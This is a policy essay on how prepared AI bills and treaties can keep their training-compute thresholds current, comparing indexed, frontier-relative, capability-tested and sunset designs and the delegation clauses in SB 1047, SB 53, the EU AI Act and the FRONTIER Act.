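A bigger problem in 2026 is that outsiders don't know the size of the largest training run. The compute column in Epoch AI's table is empty for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models released that year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, but its estimate relies on an assumption about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Based on published figures, the threshold in December 2026 is 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5 is barely above it. If the largest run has followed the trend to about 2.5 × 10^27, the threshold is 2.5 ×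 10^26 and GPT-5 is far below it.

So the rule needs confidential reports from developers, and an agency that publishes the resulting threshold each quarter without naming the company, because a small developer can't comply with a fraction of a secret number. The draft also needs a value to use when the reports are missing, as EU guidelines on modified models have. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. If the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold for models that pose systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok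 4, that is a fiftieth of the threshold based on the true figure, so the company has a good reason to ask the original developer for it.

Even with perfect reports, a single large run can change who falls under the law. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10^24. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised the threshold ninefold at the next quarterly update. The law would then have stopped covering GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, although nothing about them had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship at the time, came out that same February with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 and would soon have dropped out too.

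The company with the largest run may not have the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any other model, but that evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A company that trains inefficiently can therefore raise the threshold for its more efficient competitors.

The drafter can keep dangerous older models covered, especially open-weight models that nobody can recall, by adding a sentence: "A model that has been a covered model remains one until the agency finds, after examining it, that it no longer needs to be." *Legal Considerations* discusses a similar idea, in which models leave the frontier category once regulators understand their capabilities and risks. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions for models that have fallen out of use, or that have not materially contributed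 to a particular risk after months of deployment. The drawback of the added sentence is that the list of covered models keeps growing unless the agency examines them. If 15 new models were covered each year and the agency examined none, the list would have about 45 models after three years.

Even with that extra sentence, a frontier-relative threshold is the wrong choice for a danger that stays the same as the frontier moves, because it does not cover Kimi K2.5.

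### A compute filter followed by a capability test

Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as a first filter and then testing capabilities, which are a better guide to risk. A sample clause might read: "A developer shall test every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP before release, and a model that scores at least 80% on the designated test is a covered model." The developer measures the compute, and an agency or an approved evaluator has to run or check the test.

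Suppose the drafter had designated the hardest MATH problems as the test. In October 2023, the law would have required a test of GPT-4 but imposed no further duties on it, since even the later GPT-4o scored only about 50%. By late 2026, probably every leading model passes. The benchmark is then saturated, with scores too close to the top to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A draft should therefore describe the capability in its main text ("gives a person without training substantial help in attacking a power grid") and keep the name of the test and the pass mark in the schedule.

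The filter also goes out of date, but more slowly, because a model that exceeds it only has to be tested. At 10^25 it misses Kimi K2.5, so the drafter would have to lower it to about 5 × 10^24 to include that model. More models would then need testing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* already forecasts 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 (90% interval 51 to 119). In its 2023 data, 19 models were above 10^24 and only 4 were above 10^25.

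Companies will dispute test results, especially those near the pass mark. A model may pass with long reasoning and fail without it, so the draft has to specify the reasoning setting. A vaguer standard moves the dispute to the agency. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, covers models with capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this gives the European Commission wide leeway. The wording also compares models with the most advanced ones, so here too an older model could stop being covered. Maldonado proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition with the private sector and update it regularly.

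The most serious objection to a pure capability test is that a developer can't measure a model's capabilities before training it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, and xAI would have learned whether the model was covered only after spending the money. The test also can't trigger duties that have to start before or during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. The compute filter should trigger those duties, because a developer can predict the filter's result from its training plan. Only the duties that apply to release, such as an independent audit, need to wait for the capability test.

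### Fixed figures that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or part of it on a set date unless the legislature renews it: "This section applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and expires two years after enactment unless the legislature renews it." Until the renewal, when the legislature is supposed to review the number, only each model's compute has to be measured. In a shelved draft, the period should run from enactment, because a calendar date such as "October 30, 2025" could pass before the legislature takes up the draft.

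A sunset clause gives legislators a reason to review the number but doesn't help them choose a better one. If the legislature enacts the specimen clause in December 2026, the number will already be three years old and will stay in force until December 2028. The legislature may then miss the renewal deadline, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute, and the duties will end. Or it may renew the section unchanged because that is easiest to pass.

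It is safer to let the number expire and keep the duties, as the final SB 1047 did. Its 10^26 threshold would have applied until January 1, 2027, when a number set by California's Government Operations Agency would have replaced it. If the agency had not acted by then, the old threshold would have continued until it did. Arnold and Bernardo describe the final bill as having no updating mechanism except for inflation, but the text in *Legal Considerations* contains this one. Because of the veto, nobody knows whether the agency would have met the date.

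### Results on the two dates

The table uses a sixfold efficiency gain per year for the blank and the index, and shows the schedule as if nobody had edited it. The last three columns show which models the law would cover in December 2026.

| Form | October 2023 | December 2026 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, filled in at introduction | 10^26 | 4 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
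| Schedule, unedited | 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| Indexed to efficiency | 10^26 | 4 × 10^23 (2 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 at gains of 16 and 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One tenth of the largest run | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 on published figures, 2.5 × 10^26 on trend | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Filter of 10^25, then 80% on hard MATH problems | Covers no model | Covers almost every model above the filter | Yes | Yes | No |
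| Fixed figure with a two-year sunset | 10^26 | 10^26, until December 2028 | Yes | No | No |

GPT-4 would have been a covered model in October 2023 only under the frontier-relative rule. The blank and the index produce the same result in 2026 because they use the same arithmetic, and a maintained schedule would match them. The result depends on whether someone recalculated the number, and the form determines only who has to do it. If a sponsor wanted to cover only models beyond the known frontier, they would fill the blank with 2.5 × 10^27 instead, and the law would cover none of the three.

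If a draft has a maintainer, it is probably best to put the number in a schedule, in brackets and with a date. The number would act as a filter for the early duties, and a capability test would be used for the later ones. An index is too uncertain to set the number on its own, but it can serve as a fallback.

### Do adjustable numbers make planning harder?

A developer may order chips more than a year before it releases a model. If the threshold falls in the meantime, the developer needs safety staff and auditors that it hadn't budgeted for. Arnold and Bernardo list this worry first among the obstacles to updating and take it seriously.

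But a fixed number doesn't guarantee certainty either, because people start campaigning to replace it once it is out of date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that, according to an internal note, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. A developer planning a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP did not know whether or when the threshold would change. A review on a fixed date each year would have been easier to plan for.

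The draft can also limit each change: "A new number takes effect 180 days after publication, may differ from the old one by at most a factor of ten, and does not apply to a training run that began before publication." The exemption for runs already under way needs an end date, or a developer could keep extending an old run. At a sixfold gain per year, a constant-capability threshold becomes about 2.4 times too high during the 180-day notice period, so the agency should calculate the number for the day it takes effect, not the day it is published.

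A limit on how much an agency may change a number at once can keep a shelved draft's threshold out of date for years. Suppose the legislature enacts the 2023 number unchanged in December 2026, when it is about 260 times too high to hold capability constant. If the agency may divide it by at most ten each year while the correct number falls sixfold, the error shrinks by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, and the threshold takes about 11 years to catch up. If the limit were a factor of five, it would never catch up. The limit should apply only after the agency has made one unrestricted correction, or the sponsor should recalculate the number before introducing the bill. Arnold and Bernardo have a related worry, that an agency could multiply the number of regulated models. A limit on how many developers one change may add would address that more directly than a limit on FLOP.

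Finally, the draft needs a default that applies if nobody acts. SB 1047 kept the old number by default, which avoids a gap in the law but rewards anyone who benefits from delay. For a threshold meant to hold capability constant, a default that falls each year is better: "If the agency publishes no new number by January 1, the threshold falls to one third of its previous value." A factor of three is near the low end of the credible efficiency estimates, so this default is unlikely to lower the threshold too far in one year. Companies that think it does have a reason to bring the agency their data. But after five years of inaction, the threshold would be 243 times lower without anyone having checked what it covers, so the clause should allow only two automatic reductions in a row.

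## Giving an agency the power to update the rules

A number in a schedule stays the same unless the law gives someone the power to change it. In delegated rulemaking, a legislature gives an agency or other body the power to set or change details of a law. Small differences in how the law words that power affect whether the agency has to act, what it can change and how well its decision will hold up in court.

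### Four grants of power compared

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill grants the broadest power. It gives the administrator of its new agency "full power to promulgate rules," including power to "update or modify" technical thresholds such as those that define a high-compute AI developer or a high-performance AI chip. The stated aim is to keep protecting against major security risks as the technology changes, for instance when algorithmic efficiency improves. The administrator could raise or lower the thresholds, but because the stated aim is only protection, it provides no reason to stop regulating models that turn out to be harmless.

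The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, is more specific. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency "shall issue regulations to update" two compute thresholds, one for training a model and one for fine-tuning a model the bill already covers. The new thresholds must reflect technological developments and apply to models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. Each regulation needs approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which has seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

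Arnold and Bernardo were wrong that the final draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* could be updated only for inflation. The inflation adjustment applies only to dollar amounts, and a separate section covers the yearly regulations on compute. The summary printed with the bill describes these regulations, and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech also read the bill as letting the agency adjust the compute threshold.

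Arnold and Bernardo's worry still had some basis, because the agency could not change the $100 million cost floor. At the chip price assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have covered no additional models. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability until December 2026, the agency would have had to lower it to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 reasoning model. At that cost, no regulation under SB 1047 could have covered the model.

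A subtler fault is that the bill's criteria don't mention dangerous models below a threshold, which would be the strongest evidence for lowering it. They list the compute used to train *covered* models that are reasonably likely to enable critical harm. The agency could probably have considered models below the threshold anyway, but a company that opposed a lower threshold would have pointed to the omission.

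California's later law, SB 53, gives no agency the power to change its definitions. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.14* (2025), the Department of Technology must "make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report to the legislature is due by January 1, 2027, the same day SB 1047's first regulations would have been due. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of this power among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

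The department can at least recommend changes that SB 1047's agency could not have made. According to the committee, it may propose a definition that uses capabilities or other factors instead of compute and revenue. The statute requires it to consider five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the California law;
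- comments from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.

The last three would improve almost any grant of power. The disadvantage of the advisory model is the time it takes. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028. If efficiency improved sixfold per year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen to a sixth in the meantime.

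It is also unclear whether the department should raise or lower the threshold. Under the statute, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development," which is a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But the committee gave a reason to lower it when it justified the reviews partly by noting that a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less compute to train as methods improve.

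Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act says that the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts let the Commission change or supplement details of an EU law. The word "shall" suggests a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date. "State of the art" is as ambiguous as California's "frontier." The article mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but keeping up with the most advanced models could mean raising it.

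As *Legal Considerations* explains, the Commission can also decide that an individual model below the threshold poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A threshold that is too high therefore does less harm in the EU than in California.

| | Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 51(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Administrator of a new agency | Government Operations Agency | Department of Technology | European Commission |
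| What it can change | Technical thresholds | Two compute thresholds | Nothing; it advises on three definitions | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators |
| Stated aim | Protection against major security risks | Cover models with a significant risk of critical harm | Cover models at the frontier and well-resourced developers | Reflect the state of the art |
| First date | None in the grant itself | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | None |
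| Outside control | Public notice and comment | Approval by the Board of Frontier Models | Vote of the legislature | Parliament or Council can object |

A more recent American text, the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets an Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The same clause directs the official to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, so the official could identify a dangerous model below the threshold and have no power to cover it. A sponsor may want this restriction because it assures small companies that only Congress can bring them under the law, but the criteria should then state that aim.

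The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2," but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 and has no subsection (l). A court could probably work out that this means "frontier model," since l is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. It is still a careless mistake in the sentence that gives the official the power to act.

### Powers that go unused

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the European Commission had not committed to using its power, which it had held for well over a year. Tens of models were about to pass the 10^25 threshold, and the rules for such models were due to become enforceable in August. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three, so an act adopted on the day of Bertuzzi's report would normally have entered into force in July at the earliest, shortly before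 enforcement began. A drafter who wants to borrow the EU figure should first check the *Official Journal of the European Union*, where any later change would appear, because commentary may quote an outdated number.

The United States had a similar experience with the 10^26 placeholder in President Biden's order. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule but, as Winter and Bullock recount, abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order. The placeholder was therefore still in effect when Trump revoked the order, nearly fifteen months after Biden signed it.

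Officials often find it easier to leave a number alone, because any change gives some companies new duties or frees others from them, and whoever loses may sue. A statute can counter this by requiring the agency to publish a decision by a fixed date, even if it decides to keep the old number. American courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a law requires, but they have much less to enforce if the law only says that the agency "may" act. SB 1047 required action every year. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years and published reasons for the result, which is weaker but still makes inaction visible.

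### What American courts allow

For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they give weight to the agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive.

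*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute about electric motors. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, the judges would choose the better reading themselves, unless they found that Congress had implicitly given the department the power to write the definition.

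*Loper Bright* weakens agencies much less where Congress expressly tells them to define a term. A grant like the one in SB 1047 would probably survive a legal challenge if it were in a federal law. The May 2024 version's comparison to the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model in 2024 is a better example of what could fail. If a federal law made that comparison without naming anyone to work out the equivalent amount of compute for later years, a company could challenge any number an agency published. The agency might win, but *Legal Considerations* expects such lawsuits to make agencies more cautious.

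An express grant can also be too narrow. If the law allows an agency to change "the compute threshold," the agency may have no power to switch to a different measure when compute stops being a useful one. Congress could grant broader power, but two other doctrines limit how broad the grant can be.

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate, but Congress can let an agency set rules if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices would like a stricter test, in which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies only fill in details, but a majority declined to adopt one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). That case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission recalculates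 the fund's contribution rate every quarter, so the decision is encouraging for anyone who wants an agency to keep recalculating a compute threshold.

The major questions doctrine is the greater danger. Under it, Congress must clearly authorise an agency to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an agency that has defined frontier models by compute for ten years under a general power to set "technical conditions." A new kind of system then reaches the same capabilities with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might decide that Congress had never clearly approved the expansion.

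In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result without it. Under either approach, general words are a poor basis for a large power, so a bill meant to let the agency replace compute with a capability test should say so explicitly.

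These doctrines concern Congress and federal agencies. A state bill has to satisfy the state's own constitution, so a drafter who adapts a federal text for California or New York needs separate advice. New York's RAISE Act already grants rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

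Rulemaking procedure can cause as much trouble as legal doctrine. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* estimates that it takes several months to several years to reach a final rule. The White House also reviews economically important rules, which usually adds several months. If the whole process takes 18 months and the agency calculates its threshold at the start, a sixfold efficiency gain per year would make the threshold about 15 times too high by the time it takes effect.

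An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause." In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales of advanced chips to China. But a court may later reject an agency's justification. It is safer for the statute itself to shorten the comment period, waive White House review for routine recalculations and set a deadline for the final rule, but this gives smaller companies and outside critics less time to find mistakes.

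### Limits in the European Union

The EU treaties are more explicit about what a legislature can delegate. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. It can also let Parliament or the Council revoke the power or block a particular act made under it.

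The AI Act follows this pattern, giving the Commission the power to change the threshold for five years from August 1, 2024. The power renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

A delegated act can change details like the compute figure, but a decision to regulate companies instead of models would almost certainly need a new law. Winter and Bullock count the focus on models among the Act's fixed parts, and say it has already caused confusion about when a modified model becomes a new one. An EU drafter should therefore put anything that may need frequent changes in an annex or a numerical threshold, and word the core definition broadly enough to last.

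An American drafter can't simply copy the European right of objection, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not let one of its chambers cancel an executive decision. Congress can still overturn a regulation, but both chambers must vote to do so, with either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Three obstacles and a specimen clause

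Arnold and Bernardo name three obstacles to effective updating. Companies fear large or unpredictable changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond what they intended, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to choose a good number.

For the first problem, they recommend regular reviews with fixed procedures and timelines and enough notice for people to respond. For the third, they want the law to name a competent body and give it money, data, access to experts, and enough staff to make urgent changes between reviews. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill similarly included a team of government experts to track AI trends and inform federal agencies.

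Their main remedy for overreach is a purpose clause, which states what a law or definition is for and so limits how an agency may update it. They add that the law should specify the data, criteria and public comments the agency must consider. One of their two sample purpose clauses would confine updates to models that "represent the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The other would have the regulator exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk" to public health and safety.

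These two clauses treat uncertainty differently. Suppose nobody has tested whether Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model from the last section, helps people attack power grids. Under the first clause, the regulator could cover it only if there was evidence of increased risk or if it was the most advanced model in some field. Under the second, the regulator could cover it until there was enough evidence that it was harmless. Drafters should prefer the first clause if they worry mainly about overreach, and the second if they worry more about untested models. The first clause also joins two different purposes with "or," so an agency could use it to keep covering the most advanced models, to keep covering models that pose a set level of danger, or to switch between the two. A draft about one danger should leave out the words about the most advanced models.

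The sample text below is for a federal bill of that kind. It assumes that the bill puts its numbers in a schedule, as recommended in the last section, and describes the dangerous capability in section X.

> (a) Power. The Administrator shall by regulation keep Schedule 1 up to date. The Administrator may raise or lower a threshold, change the rules for counting compute, replace a designated test, or replace training compute with a measure of capability.
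>
> (b) Purpose. Schedule 1 shall cover models that materially increase the risk of the harm described in section X. The Administrator may not use this section to cover a model for any other reason, and shall remove a model that poses little or no such risk.
>
> (c) Criteria. The Administrator shall consider the smallest amount of compute with which any developer, covered or not, has reached the capability in section X; current estimates of algorithmic efficiency; the number of developers that a change would add; whether developers can predict before training that this Act will cover them; and whether others can verify the result.
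>
> (d) Deadline. The Administrator shall publish a proposal by July 1 each year and a final decision with reasons by December 31, even if the decision is to change nothing. A change takes effect 180 days after publication.
>
> (e) Urgent changes. If an evaluation finds the capability in a model below the threshold, the Administrator may cover that model immediately, for no more than 180 days.
>
> (f) Default. If the Administrator publishes no final decision by December 31, the compute threshold falls to one third of its previous value. This may happen no more than twice in a row.

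Paragraph (a) is long because it lists each kind of change, so that a court applying the major questions doctrine does not have to guess whether Congress approved it. Someone will probably object to the power to replace compute altogether as the measure. If the sponsor has to give up that power, the bill should at least require the agency to recommend a new measure to Congress, as SB 53 does for its definitions.

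Paragraph (b) states a single purpose. It requires evidence of risk before the agency covers a model, so it is closer to Arnold and Bernardo's first clause. Paragraph (c) mentions developers "covered or not", which avoids the gap in SB 1047's criteria.

Paragraph (e) carries the greatest risk of abuse, since an official could use it against a company the government dislikes. The 180-day limit helps, and a sponsor could add a right to a quick appeal. The default in paragraph (f) is an automatic formula like those described in the last section. Because Congress sets the new number itself, the default works even if a court restricts the agency's powers.

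A clause that lets an agency update the rules can itself be out of date when Congress adopts it. California's SB 1047 required the state's audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. If Newsom had signed the bill, the institute's name in it would have been wrong by June 2025, before the state agency had issued its first regulations. Such a clause therefore needs its own row in the audit ledger.

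### Adjusting a treaty

Treaties are harder to update because each government normally has to ratify a change before it is bound. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, found a way around this for numbers. Its Article 2(9) lets the parties decide at a meeting to adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The procedure has five steps:

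1. A proposal goes to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The treaty's depositary notifies all parties.
5. Six months later, the new limits normally bind everyone, including the countries that voted against them.

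This allowed the parties to respond quickly to new evidence. The original treaty required a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure can't add a new chemical. That takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, and it entered into force in 2019. Similarly, the parties to an AI treaty could adjust a training-compute threshold by vote, but they would need an amendment to cover inference compute if the treaty didn't include it. It would be wise to list several measures from the start, even if some have no limit yet, so that the parties can set those limits later by adjustment.

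The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has no such procedure. An amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it. This requirement matters little for the Convention, which consists of general principles and contains no compute thresholds. It would be a serious fault in the kind of treaty *The Closing Window* calls for, where the compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve. Chatham House's advice to include an amendment mechanism is too general to prevent this problem, since a mechanism that requires unanimous acceptance would satisfy it.

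An adjustment procedure also has to work in domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held in *NRDC v. EPA* that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges were concerned about letting an international body make binding American law. Congress had dealt with a related problem in the Clean Air Act by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule if the treaty's became faster. A prepared AI treaty needs a similar implementing bill, requiring a named agency to issue a regulation when the parties adjust a threshold. If the drafters prepare only the treaty text, the first adjustment could change a country's international obligations without changing what its companies have to do.

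### Building the agency first

The power to update rules is of little use to an agency that can't evaluate a model or hire people who can. Building this capacity is central to a strategy that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

They start from four assumptions. AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to handle them. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. And building capable institutions takes years, so governments can't wait for the danger to appear.

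They distrust early detailed rules because governments have predicted technology badly. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, tried to regulate home taping, but personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. They would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" instead of fixing the definition in a statute. The measures they want immediately include confidential reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers, government evaluation of models, better security against theft, and much faster hiring. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

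Many of these measures would place little burden on companies. By Winter and Bullock's account, the abandoned Commerce Department rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The burden on the government could be much greater, which is why they use the word "radical". They would have the government spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify this.

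That argument is more convincing for money than for political capital. A legislature has time for only a few AI bills, and a vote spent on hiring reform may not be available for safety duties. The argument also can't be used to rank proposals, because almost any measure might have a 5% chance of helping.

Winter and Bullock answer several objections, including that a government with more power to regulate may be too eager to use it. They accept that this could happen, and propose oversight by elected officials and a preference for measures that are hard to abuse, such as evaluations. They also leave out any expansion of emergency powers because of the danger of government abuse. As a warning, they cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company over its position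 in a contract negotiation. That dispute is a good reason to reread the emergency section of any older draft, including the Center for AI Policy's. The earlier audit found that section sound because its terms were still current.

They argue that even if private bodies did most of the regulating, as some people propose, someone in government would still have to license and supervise them. This seems right. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, private organisations would assess the largest developers, but the Under Secretary would have to judge whether each organisation's methods are good enough and revoke its licence if they become obsolete.

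The weakest part of the strategy is its timing. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may no longer be enough if severe risks appear, but they give no test for when that has happened. The White House's June 2026 order came two months after their essay, and according to the Center for American Progress, the government was soon deciding in practice when a company could release a model. A government may start regulating before it has built the institutions Winter and Bullock recommend.

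Someone who maintains a shelved draft should prepare two bills. The first would fund the agency, let it hire quickly and require confidential reports from developers. It could pass in an ordinary year, since it would place few demands on companies and legislators wouldn't have to agree about how dangerous AI is. The second would contain the safety duties and the specimen delegation, and would be held until a policy window opens. If the first bill passes, the agency will already have the compute figures and evaluators it needs to set the number in the second. If it fails, its funding and hiring provisions should go into the second bill, and the deadline for the agency's first decision should leave time to recruit someone who can do the calculation.

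## Who maintains a draft, how often, and what prompts a revision

Two prepared bills are only useful in a crisis if somebody has kept them current. The audit ledger lists what can expire, but someone has to open it, so a draft also needs a maintenance routine:

1. One named person owns the text, a second can take over, and an outside organisation has agreed in writing to adopt the draft if both leave or the money runs out.
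2. The owner keeps a single record of every change, with the date, the old and new wording, and the reason.
3. Twice a year the owner goes through the whole ledger.
4. Between these reviews, certain events send the owner back to the rows they affect.
5. Once a year, someone who didn't write the draft tries to get it ready for introduction in two days.
6. The owner withdraws a draft that is no longer sound.

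The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, follows the first two steps for a simpler document, a list called *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), which its staff were still updating in May 2026. The list has a date, a contact for corrections, and a note explaining why staff added a 2005 declaration about Hurricane Katrina. The contact in April 2025 was a different person, so the job seems to have passed from one employee to another without interrupting the updates. In April 2025 the page showed two dates for its last update, April 7 at the top and April 18 at the bottom, so it is safer to write the date in only one place.

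### Is twice a year often enough?

The twice-yearly interval comes from a memo written for an event in early 2026 and later posted online. Its author expects AI to suddenly become the most important issue in American politics, in a moment like February 2020. Officials will have no time to think, so they will use the plans and contacts they already have. The author therefore recommends that every AI organisation keep a runbook with specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and revise it twice a year. The author suggests finding gaps by imagining that the crisis has begun and asking what you wish you had already done.

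There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The author reports hearing from some people that planning inspired by the memo was very helpful in the response to the Hugging Face incident, but doesn't say who they were or what they did differently. The author also admits to not having finished such a plan for their own job.

Six months is a reasonable review interval for a runbook, which consists mostly of names and tasks. Choosing an interval for compute thresholds is harder. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, a threshold with a threefold tolerance goes wrong after about seven months, a few weeks after a six-month review. If efficiency improves 16-fold per year, or the tolerance is only twofold, the threshold goes wrong before the review.

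The owner can make the same two reviews more useful by calculating the number for three months ahead, the middle of the interval. The threshold is then slightly too low at the start of the interval and slightly too high at the end.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Largest error if the number is right on the review date | Largest error if it is right three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
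| 6 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 16 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 60 | 7.7 times | 2.8 times |

With this adjustment, two reviews a year are enough for a tolerance of three even at the highest estimate. But the owner has to start each calculation from a recently tested model and use a roughly correct rate. If the owner assumes a gain of 6 and the true gain is 60, the threshold will be about five times too high by the next review.

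Names can change overnight, so no regular review is frequent enough to keep them current. If an owner had reviewed a draft only in April and October 2025, the draft would have had the wrong name for the US AI Safety Institute for about four months.

### Events that prompt an early review

It is easier to write down in advance a sign that a draft needs revising, one that anyone can check. An owner who instead promises to revise it "when something important happens" has to decide every week whether something important has happened.

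| Event | Sign | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New efficiency estimate | It would move the threshold by more than the tolerable error | Compute thresholds |
| Major incident | A developer or government confirms that an AI system harmed or broke into an outside organisation | Incident definitions, reporting deadlines, emergency powers |
| New leading developer | A company missing from the list of test cases enters the top five on a named capability index | Definitions of "developer," revenue and spending floors |
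| Court ruling | The Supreme Court or a federal appeals court rules on a statute or doctrine in the ledger | Delegation clauses, legal references |
| Election | The presidency, a governorship or control of a chamber changes hands | Agencies, executive orders, likely sponsors |
| End of a legislative session | The legislature's calendar | References to pending bills, dates, budget years |

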